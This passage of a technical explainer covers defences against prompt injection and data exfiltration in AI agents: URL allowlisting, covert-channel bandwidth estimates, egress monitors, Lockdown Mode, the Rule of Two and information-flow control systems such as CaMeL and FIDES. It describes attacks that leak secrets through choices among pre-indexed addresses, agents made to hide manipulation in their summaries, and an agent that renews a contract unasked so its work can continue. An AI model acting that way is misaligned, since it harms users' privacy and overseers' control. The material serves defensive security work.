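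OpenAI instead approves individual web addresses. A crawler, a program that explores public pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so the addresses it records are much less likely to contain a user's private data. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the model has just composed an address that ends in an employee's salary, the index almost certainly won't contain it.

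The crawler must work independently of conversations. If the index also recorded addresses from conversations, an address containing someone's salary could enter the index and pass the check the next time.

When the software finds a match, the agent can load the page or image without asking. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. The warning displays the address and a notice that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts an address that the user has typed into the chat. This exception makes sense because the user, not the model, chose the address.

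OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking user data through the web address itself. It doesn't promise that a page is truthful, free of planted instructions or safe to visit. Once the warning appears, the protection depends on the user, who may be tired of warnings and ignore it.

### How much a permitted request can carry

The check stops the agent from writing a secret into an address, but the secret can still determine which recorded address the agent requests. An attacker could own 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, and have the agent spell out a password by visiting the page for each character in order. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes such an attack, called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to addresses, but a researcher named Bado got around that restriction by using addresses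 prepared in advance.

If a secret can influence which of *N* permitted requests the agent makes, each request can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. With eight addresses, for instance, one request distinguishes eight possibilities, or three bits. A secret of *B* bits therefore needs at least

*B* / log<sub>2</sub> *N*

requests, rounded up. For a 128-bit key and 36 addresses, each request carries up to 5.17 bits, so 25 requests are enough. With 4,096 addresses, each carries up to 12 bits, and 11 requests are enough. The attacker needs more than a hundred times as many pages to cut the number of requests by just over half.

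These numbers are minimums. A real attack might need more, because the model has to encode the key correctly, and the small model in the Silent Egress experiments often failed when it had to split a key.

#### Caps and caching

A cap on requests limits the total amount of information an agent can leak. Five requests, each to one of 36 addresses, carry at most 26 bits, which leaves 102 bits of the 128-bit key unknown, far too many to guess. But a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so three requests would be enough to reveal it. A cap therefore protects long random keys much better than salaries, door codes or yes-or-no facts such as whether the company is about to miss a payment. The cap also has to apply across sessions, because an agent that makes five requests a day could leak the whole key in five days if the planted text reached it each day. A low cap would also stop research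 tasks that involve dozens of pages.

Rehberger proposes preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or saving each response for a few minutes so that a repeat visit never reaches the attacker's server. An attacker who needs the letter "e" twice would then have a problem. The effect depends on how many addresses he has and whether he can tell in what order the requests were made, since, as Rehberger notes, they may arrive out of order. For the 128-bit key, the minimum numbers of requests are:

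| | 36 addresses | 4,096 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed, order known | 25 | 11 |
| No repeats, order known | 30 | 11 |
| No repeats, order unknown | Impossible | 14 |

An attacker who has 36 addresses and can't tell the order of visits learns only whether the agent visited each page, which is at most 36 bits per session. With 128 addresses, he could assign one to each bit of the key and have the agent visit only the pages whose bits are 1. Caching therefore works well against an attacker with a few dozen indexed pages, but hardly at all against one with thousands.

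Rehberger thinks many larger websites already have 36 suitable pages in the index, and that an attacker could go much further by teaching the model a vocabulary of thousands. He still calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement because it makes attacks more complicated. He also worries that the check will be adopted unevenly. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, and he expects that some OpenAI developers may not know they should use the new one. He had not tested whether OpenAI already limits repeat visits.

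In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Claude's page-fetching tool that revealed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. An attacker can therefore no longer use a page to give the tool a set of addresses to choose from, but the tool also can't follow a legitimate page's link to its source.

### Confinement and covert channels

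Operating system designers faced this problem in the 1970s. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on his own data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". By the calculation above, a bill with 1,000 possible amounts carries just under ten bits.

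Lampson called such a bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to convey information, and used "covert channel" for features that are not. For example, one program can vary how heavily it computes, and another can detect the pattern from how slowly the computer runs. The timing of an agent's messages is also a covert channel.

Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, which prevents a confined program from keeping anything between runs or calling any other program. He considered it impractical. A weaker rule allows calls to other programs if each is trustworthy or itself confined. The list of approved domains that EchoLeak got past broke this rule because it included a Teams service that would forward a request to any address. Another rule requires the customer to determine everything the program puts into a channel. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill himself from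 published prices. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who types an address determines the request.

If these measures are too demanding, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found in a 1975 reply that systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

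#### An egress monitor

Metere's monitor, presented in May 2026, applies this idea of limited leakage to agents. It passes every outgoing text through up to ten stages. The first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts fields into a standard order. Later stages block credentials, estimate how much hidden data a message could hold and replace synonyms with a standard word. Each destination has a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. When suspicious messages have used up the budget, the monitor delays or cancels further ones.

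Metere tested the monitor by hiding random bits in messages and trying to recover them after the messages passed through it, with twenty trials per hiding method. With every stage enforced, he recovered nothing from any of the text channels. With the default settings, most stages only record what they find, so data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks got through intact, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

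Completely closing some channels would delay messages or ruin images. When the monitor only rounded the times when messages were sent, about a fifth of the timing channel remained. Sending messages on a fixed schedule removed the rest but made users wait. The order of *N* images can carry log<sub>2</sub>(*N*!) bits, or 4.6 bits for four images. The monitor removes this channel by sorting the images by a code computed from their contents. An image's overall brightness can also carry data. Making every image equally bright would ruin them, so the monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to three bits per image.

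The results don't prove that the monitor stops all hidden data. Metere tested his own company's product with his own decoders, and a result of zero means only that those decoders recovered nothing. Another decoder might recover some of the data, and a hiding method he didn't try might get data past the monitor. Every test message contained hidden data, so the results don't show how often full enforcement would delay or damage messages without any.

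The facts in a message can carry data too. If planted text told the assistant to promise payment on Thursday when a secret bit is 0 and on Friday when it is 1, changing the spacing or substituting synonyms would not remove that bit. To remove it, a stage would have to change the date.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, comes much closer to allowing no outgoing traffic. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for organisations, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. It is meant for people who handle sensitive data, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

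With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages. These copies are on OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives no request and the attacker can't learn anything from which page the agent chooses. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, downloading files for analysis, and using deep research or agent mode. Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, but they can still upload files and generate images.

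Connected apps, such as a mailbox or a document store, are harder to restrict because they can send data out themselves. For example, an agent can leak data by commenting on a shared document that an attacker can read. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, ChatGPT on personal accounts can use data it has already copied from an app, but it can't query the app live or change anything in it. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result.

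Willison (2026) welcomes the setting because its mechanisms are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

The setting does not affect Codex's network access, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't escape through apps or unforeseen techniques. Memory also continues to work, and users can turn the setting off for a single chat. A secret that ChatGPT saves to memory in a locked chat could therefore leak in an unlocked one. To prevent this kind of leak, Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing between runs.

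An agent can give false answers even when its outgoing traffic is blocked. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports tests in which text planted in a PDF and in a note on GitHub made a browser's agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommend an invented company. The planted text also made the agent hide the manipulation in its summaries. Trail of Bits did not test Lockdown Mode, but the mode allows uploaded PDFs, so a similar attack could work there, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, if the clerk uploaded a supplier's statement, planted text could make ChatGPT tell her that the supplier had already confirmed its new bank account, and she might pay a fraudster even though no data had leaked.

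### Meta's Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode takes away an agent's ability to communicate. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets developers choose which ability to give up. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
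- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

Meta based its Agents Rule of Two partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's rule also counts access to sensitive systems and the ability to make changes, so it covers harms such as redirected payments, which the trifecta leaves out.

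The office assistant has all three properties, so the company would have to remove one. Without A, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which would exclude new suppliers and offer no protection if someone broke into a trusted sender's mailbox. Without B, it could work only with test data, which is useless to an accounts department. The company would therefore have to remove C, either by letting the assistant write only to approved recipients or by having it draft messages and payments for the clerk to approve.

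An agent can also change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, searches the web, and then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The office assistant would also have to lose its ability to change payments at that point, because the text from the web would still be in its context.

The rule applies to one session at a time, and Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session. Saved notes can carry untrusted text into a session that appears to have only B and C, so developers should count notes of unknown origin as untrustworthy.

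Meta claims that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. This is true when code removes an ability, but not when the agent keeps the third property under a user's supervision, because the user may confirm a request blindly, as Meta warns. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's replies or the agent's own mistakes, so an assistant with only B and C can still misread a digit and pay the wrong account.

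### Valid values that are false

A fixed format can catch some of those mistakes. Suppose the payments system accepts only a form with a supplier, an account number, an amount and a date. International account numbers include check digits, so ordinary code can detect most misread ones. The form also has no field for a persuasive explanation.

The assistant then submits a form to pay £18,400 to the account ending in 4471, due on Friday. The form is valid because the supplier exists, the amount matches the invoice, and the fraudster's bank account is real, so its check digits are correct. The money still goes to the wrong person, because the code cannot determine from the form who owns the account.

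The company could remove the account number from the form. The assistant would choose a supplier from a list, and the payments system would fill in the account already on file. Planted text could no longer introduce a new account through the form, though the assistant could still pay the wrong supplier or pay too early. When a supplier changed banks, an employee would have to update the record.

An output can contain correct values and still request an action that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses, so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI recommends requiring independent approval for such new commitments while letting routine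 invoices go through.

A cap can limit the loss when the other rules fail. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support employee whose employer expects some customers to mislead him and so uses software to limit the refunds he can give. For the payments system, the right cap is hard to choose. A cap of £20,000 would allow the £18,400 payment, while a cap of £5,000 would stop it but also send every honest invoice above that amount to the clerk.

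## Tracking where data came from

The fraudster's account number passed every check on the payment form because the form didn't record that the number came from an outsider's email. Information-flow control records where data came from by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label along when a program copies or uses the data. It blocks any output whose label breaks a rule. FlowSeal does part of this by labeling records with their owners. Other systems also label how much a source is trusted, and track both labels through every step of an agent's work.

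### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning gave the method its mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, as *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) summarises it, each value has a security class, and information may flow from one place to another only if the ordering of the two classes permits it. The simplest ordering for secrecy has two labels, public and secret, and forbids only the flow of secret data into public files. For integrity, trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where the rules require trusted data.

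A value that depends on several others gets the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each of theirs. Mathematicians call this label the join and write it ⊔. (A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a join, and a matching combination in the other direction.) If the office assistant writes a sentence that draws on the payroll file and on a supplier's email, the sentence gets the worse half of each label:

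(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that labels can also name people. Suppose the clerk and the payroll manager may read the salaries, while the clerk and the supplier may read the invoice. Only the clerk may read a document that draws on both, because the join keeps only the readers they have in common. Integrity labels can list everyone who might have written a value. When two values are combined, the join merges their lists, since anyone on either list could have influenced the result.

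### Noninterference

A system satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs never changes what an outsider observes. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let Obs(*d*) be everything the supplier observes when the assistant works with data *d*. Noninterference requires

Obs(*d*<sub>1</sub>) = Obs(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

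for every such pair. For example, the company could give the assistant the same errand twice with different salaries in the payroll file. If the supplier got different messages, or the same messages in a different order, the salaries had influenced them. The integrity version changes the outsider's email instead and compares the payments.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft consider noninterference too strict for agents because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after a step that might have read a secret. They prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. For any fixed sequence of steps, the public results must not depend on secret data, but secret data may influence which sequence the agent chooses. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the user's messages, the agent's configuration and the tool descriptions can be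 trusted. It does not cover the timing or size of network traffic.

### The assistant's context after two reads

The clerk's request is trusted and public. When the assistant reads the supplier's email, its context becomes untrusted, and when it opens the payroll file, the context becomes secret too. A language model can use any part of its context in anything it writes, so the cautious course is to give each output the joined label of everything the model has read.

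Costa and colleagues propose two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The secrecy rule allows an agent to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. A message to the supplier now breaks the secrecy rule because the supplier may not read anything derived from the payroll. A change to a payment breaks the integrity rule because an outsider's text may have caused it.

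The software refuses both actions even when the email contains no planted text. An honest supplier who asks when he will be paid therefore gets no reply, even if the assistant would have written only a date.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

The assistant would keep more of its abilities if the model that chooses its actions never read the supplier's email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tools, while a quarantined model with no privileged tools reads untrusted text.

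Suppose the clerk wants to send her manager a summary of the email. The privileged model calls the mail tool, but the software stores the email and gives the model only a variable name, such as `email_1`. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarize `email_1`, and the software stores the result as `summary_1`. Finally, the privileged model calls the mail tool to send `summary_1` to the manager. Text planted in the email can make the summary false or empty, but it can't add a recipient, because the privileged model chooses the recipients and never reads the planted text.

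### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built this pattern into a system called CaMeL, in which the privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to tell O'Brien when the company will pay the invoice mentioned in his latest email. A simplified plan might be:

```
mail    = latest_email(sender="O'Brien")
number  = quarantined("Find the invoice number", mail)
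payment = look_up_payment(number)
send_email(to=contacts("O'Brien"), body=payment.due_date)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, before anyone opens the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs it line by line. At the second line, the interpreter hands the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer.

The interpreter also tracks which values each result depends on. According to Girrens and Wang, it gives every value "capabilities" that record where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks them against a policy for that tool. If planted text made the quarantined model return another supplier's invoice number, the program would look up that supplier's payment without any change to the plan. A policy that lets O'Brien read only his own payment dates would then stop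 the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the protection of the plan control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step to the plan. This guarantee assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It doesn't cover the values passed to the tools, which only the policies protect. Girrens and Wang point out that such policies can express conditions that a comparison of labels can't, but the company has to write each one correctly. Without a policy about payment dates, O'Brien would have received the other supplier's.

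### FIDES

CaMeL fixes the plan in advance. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks each step after seeing the previous result, but restricts what the model sees.

When a tool returns a record, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It shows the model any field that would leave the context's label unchanged, and stores the rest as variables. For example, the model might see the amount and date of a bank transaction but only a variable name in place of the description, which the other party wrote. The model can pass that variable to a tool without reading its contents. Since every argument keeps its own label, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

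Some tasks need more than this. Costa and colleagues take the request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, to create a calendar entry:

1. The mail tool fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text as variables.
2. An isolated model reads them and answers only yes or no. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label records both that it is untrusted and that it is a yes-or-no value.
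3. The main model inspects the answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, which FIDES also stores.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable, and the software checks the call against the policy.

A strict policy would block the last step because the context now contains untrusted data. The company can use a looser policy that allows an untrusted yes-or-no answer, since a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but his email couldn't make the agent forward the clerk's mail.

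#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
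| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, averaged over the four groups. It completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no checks. It did worst in travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding data only made the work harder. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better. With o1, FIDES's travel result rose from 41% to 68% and its lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points, though both o1 and the model used for the earlier results are now old.

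The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The last result is partly due to how they assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so every route the attacks used already had the right label, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks will come.

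### Work and errors beyond the labels' reach

#### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks require reading the data before choosing the steps. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its chat tasks in this group, but only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these on purpose, because its labels can't distinguish instructions the user wanted followed from instructions a stranger added.

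The clerk's request to "deal with" the supplier's email has the same problem, because CaMeL's privileged model would have to write a program without knowing what the supplier wants. The clerk would first have to read the email and give a narrower instruction, which is some of the work she hoped to hand over.

#### Leaks through branching

Suppose that if the company has enough cash, the assistant sends a supplier a message promising payment on Friday, and otherwise it sends nothing. The message contains no secret, so it satisfies explicit secrecy. But a supplier who hears nothing may work out that the company is short of money.

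Girrens and Wang address this in SPA, a system that checks a complete plan before running any of it. Every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that leads to it. If the condition depends on the company's bank balance, no step in either branch may send anything to a supplier. Both branches get the label because the check happens before it is determined which one will run. This closes the leak, but it also prevents the company from looking at its balance and then promising a supplier a date, which is ordinary business practice.

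#### False content

A quarantined model can copy a false statement as accurately as a true one. If the policy lets untrusted text into the body of a message, the clerk's manager may receive a summary that the fraudster wrote. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful despite the checks. They discounted several, including some that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That is a fair way to score their policy, but the altered text still misleads the person who reads it.

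A rule that only trusted payment details can reach the payments system would block the fraudster's account number, but it would also block an honest supplier's new number until somebody confirmed it.

Trusted data doesn't guarantee a sensible action either. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could have written them. Without inspecting them, the model treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule because the model had used only trusted amounts and dates.

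#### Wrong labels and policies

People assign the labels and write the policies. If the company marks its whole mailbox as trusted because it owns the mail server, the software will follow that label and let a fraudster's email change a payment.

The descriptions that tell a model what its tools do can also come from an untrustworthy supplier. SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions from the model. The model plans with tools it imagines based on the user's request, and the software then looks for real tools that match. In tests with GPT-5.4 nano, about three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching stage. The agent completed 14.1% of tasks in this mode even without label checks, compared with 53.0% when it could read the descriptions.

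### Label creep

The join never makes a label less restrictive, so an agent tends to lose permissions as it works. Researchers call this label creep. If the assistant makes ten tool calls and reads the payroll on the third, that call and the seven after it carry the secret label, whereas if it reads the payroll last, only the tenth call does.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far a better arrangement of agents could slow this down. For a task *τ* and a network of agents *G*, they define utility loss as

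*L*(*τ*, *G*) = number of high-sensitivity tool calls / total number of tool calls.

A call is high-sensitivity if it introduces a sensitive label or runs while the agent already has one. The loss is 0.8 in the first version of the errand and 0.1 in the second. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, they subtract the loss in an ideal network *G*<sub>min</sub>, which has a direct link between two agents only if the task requires one to use the other's results:

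*L*<sub>excess</sub>(*τ*, *G*) = *L*(*τ*, *G*) − *L*(*τ*, *G*<sub>min</sub>).

They compared this ideal with nine other networks. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other. In a star, messages pass through a central agent; in a ring, through neighbours; and in a hierarchy, through managers. The other five networks had random links. Most of the simulations used five working agents and tasks of 20 tool calls. An agent that received sensitive context kept the label permanently.

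With four sensitive calls per task, the star lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3, while the mesh matched the ideal. When a message passes through an intermediary, the intermediary picks up the message's label and spreads it to agents that did not need the data. Across the nine networks, those with a larger share of the possible links tended to lose less utility, with a correlation as strong as −0.96.

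That figure comes from a simulation that used random graphs as tasks and ran no language model. The correlation is based on nine networks. The loss is also only a proxy. It counts every call under a sensitive label as lost, although a policy might allow many of these calls, such as one that sends the payroll to the payroll manager.

More links mean more traffic to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of twenty has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network as a compromise, which should need 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But their five-agent example had 7 of the mesh's 10 links, so its good result is weak evidence for sparse networks.

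Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the loss. For example, the company could have one agent handle payroll and another answer suppliers. But no arrangement of agents removes the loss that the task itself causes. If four of 20 calls introduce sensitive data, the loss is at least 20%. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents will also need a safe way to lower labels.

### Declassification

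Declassification means deliberately lowering a secrecy label so that someone may receive the data. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Both are exceptions to the system's security rules, and the agent's own model is a poor choice to grant them once it has read untrusted text, because that text may influence its decision.

The user is a better choice, provided that the request really came from her. If the company enforces only the integrity rule of Costa and colleagues, the clerk can have the assistant send the payroll to an auditor as long as it has not yet read any outside mail. The context is still trusted at that point, so the software can presume that she intended the release. After the assistant has read the supplier's email, the software would refuse the same call.

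FIDES also allows exceptions for small answers, such as the yes or no about a meeting. One yes or no reveals little, but the label doesn't record how many the agent has received. Joining two identical labels gives the same label, so twenty yes-or-no answers together have the same label as one. A company that relies on this exception needs a separate limit on the number of questions.

#### Recovery in APPA

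In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) treat declassification as one of several ways to recover from a blocked action. They prove that if a tool call is blocked because the context is too secret or too untrusted, the agent cannot unblock it by reading more, since reading only adds restrictions. APPA therefore shows the agent the approved ways to recover.

One way out is a ruling by an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model. The ruling covers a single call exactly as written and leaves the label of the context unchanged, so the agent can't reuse the ruling for another recipient. The company decides in advance what each authority may approve, which limits the damage if a model in that role makes a mistake. Another way out is a sanitizer, a trusted program that produces a cleaned copy of the data, for example one without names.

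The agent can also avoid the problem by having a temporary copy of itself read risky material. For example, before opening an unfamiliar web page about a software fault, the agent starts a copy that inherits its context and the context's label. The copy reads the page and returns only a form with, say, a ticket number and a severity level. APPA then discards the copy's context. A malicious page could still make the copy choose the wrong severity, so the company has to decide whether to trust that field. Discarding the context also doesn't undo anything the copy did in the outside world.

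APPA checks a tool call against the label the context would have after the call. For example, if a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, checking the call against the current label would let it through, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

In tests on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate scenarios, agents with APPA completed 88–90% of the runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Blocking was enough to stop the attacks in these scenarios, but the agent needed the recovery options to complete many of the runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 35.0% without the suggested ways out and to 56.5% without the temporary branches, and still no attack succeeded.

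Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36–46% of Bench-Corp runs, and 26–35% of attacks succeeded against them. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves and acknowledge that the policies left out several of the benchmark's requirements, such as the exact recipient of a message. The comparison therefore reflects the incomplete policies more than FIDES itself. APPA's own proofs assume that someone has correctly described what each tool reads and sends.

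### Labels across requests

An agent that saves data for use in later sessions must also save the labels that show where the data came from. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday she tells it to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent has kept the number but lost its label, it will treat the attacker's account as part of a trusted request.

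SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. On Tuesday the planning model reads only the description, which is enough to include the invoice in its plan. The checker applies Monday's label to that plan and blocks the payment to an untrusted account. SPA doesn't send the reason back to the planning model for another try, because an attacker could use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

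With GPT-5.4 nano, the label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the rejected plans passed untrusted tool results to a tool that required trusted input, which many legitimate tasks involve. Successful attacks fell from 0.4% to zero, but only four of 949 attempts had succeeded without the checks, so there were few attacks to prevent.

Girrens and Wang also split each task into several requests. On these split tasks, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even when the planning model could read the stored values, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that these attacks barely test whether stored text can take over a later request, so the low rates are weak evidence that SPA's memory is safe.

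### Labels in rewritten memories

SPA keeps results as separate items. An assistant's long-term memory is harder to label because the model rewrites what it saves. The note that a supplier needs no telephone check was based on a web page, but a digital signature on it would prove only that the assistant wrote it.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign each memory and also record its parents, the entries that were in the context when the model wrote it. Each parent *p* of a new entry *c* gets a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the entry. Trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so higher numbers are worse. The new entry takes the worst value among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*:

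trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

The note about telephone checks would inherit the web page's value of 3. The assistant could still recall the note, but the software would refuse a payment change that relied on it. Ouyang and Hou prove that an entry stays untrusted no matter how often the model rewrites it, as long as every weight along the chain exceeds the threshold.

It is hard to ensure that the weights do so. In one simulation, the measured influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The last value is below the threshold of 0.3, so the software loses the connection and treats the note as fully trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative, but it favours the attacker. They also offer a stricter default that treats such entries as untrusted, but it causes more false alarms. Giving every parent a weight of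 1 also avoids the problem, but it brings back label creep, because everything the agent retrieves then passes on its label.

In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The test used fixed attacker moves and no live model, so it confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would protect a live agent. In 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the harmful action in 25% of runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage, but with so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

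MemLineage can also repair a payment by replacing an untrusted recipient with one from a trusted bill. On six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, this stopped every attack and completed five of the six tasks. However, the benchmark's correct answers were used as the trusted bill, so a company would need its own reliable source, such as the supplier's existing contract.

### Labels between agents

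Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. A coordinator received a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. It called a database agent to fetch the records and a notification agent to send the summary. The database contained a planted instruction to email the records to an outside address.

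The database agent and the coordinator both treated the records as untrusted data, so their plans didn't change. But the coordinator then included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent, and CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted text as part of its instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

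The agents had no policies on what data their tools could send, so a rule against emailing applicants' details outside the company might have stopped the leak, but it would not have restored the plan. The researchers argue that, under mild assumptions, a hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity as a whole if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Protecting each agent separately still helps against attacks that must change the plan of the agent that first reads the planted text. It stopped one such attack, OMNI-Leak, in all five trials.

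The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The coordinator would tell the notification agent to send Julie the attached summary, which would travel separately with a record of its origin. The notification agent's privileged model would read the instruction but not the summary.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from protecting the agents individually, perhaps because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the boundary between agents. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was only modest for the strongest models.

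## How restrictions are tested

Multi-CaMeL's attack success rate of zero would mean little on its own, because an agent that refused every request would also score zero. A useful test therefore reports several quantities together. The last column shows how the office assistant would score if it refused every request.

| Quantity | What it counts | An assistant that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
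| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal | 0% (perfect) |
| Leakage per item | Share of protected facts that reach someone not entitled to them | 0% (perfect) |
| Utility without attack | Share of legitimate tasks completed when nobody interferes | 0% |
| Utility under attack | Share completed correctly, without harmful side effects, despite planted text | 0% |
| Harmless actions blocked | Share of legitimate actions that a restriction refuses | 100% |
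| Cost | Extra time, computing and approvals per task | The clerk does all the work herself |

Success rate and leakage can differ widely. An attack that extracts one salary out of ten and an attack that extracts all ten may each count as one success, but leakage is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. Utility under attack captures sabotage, such as planted text that steals nothing but makes the assistant abandon the clerk's task. Blocked actions need a separate count because an agent may finish the task another way after a refusal, which takes longer but doesn't reduce utility.

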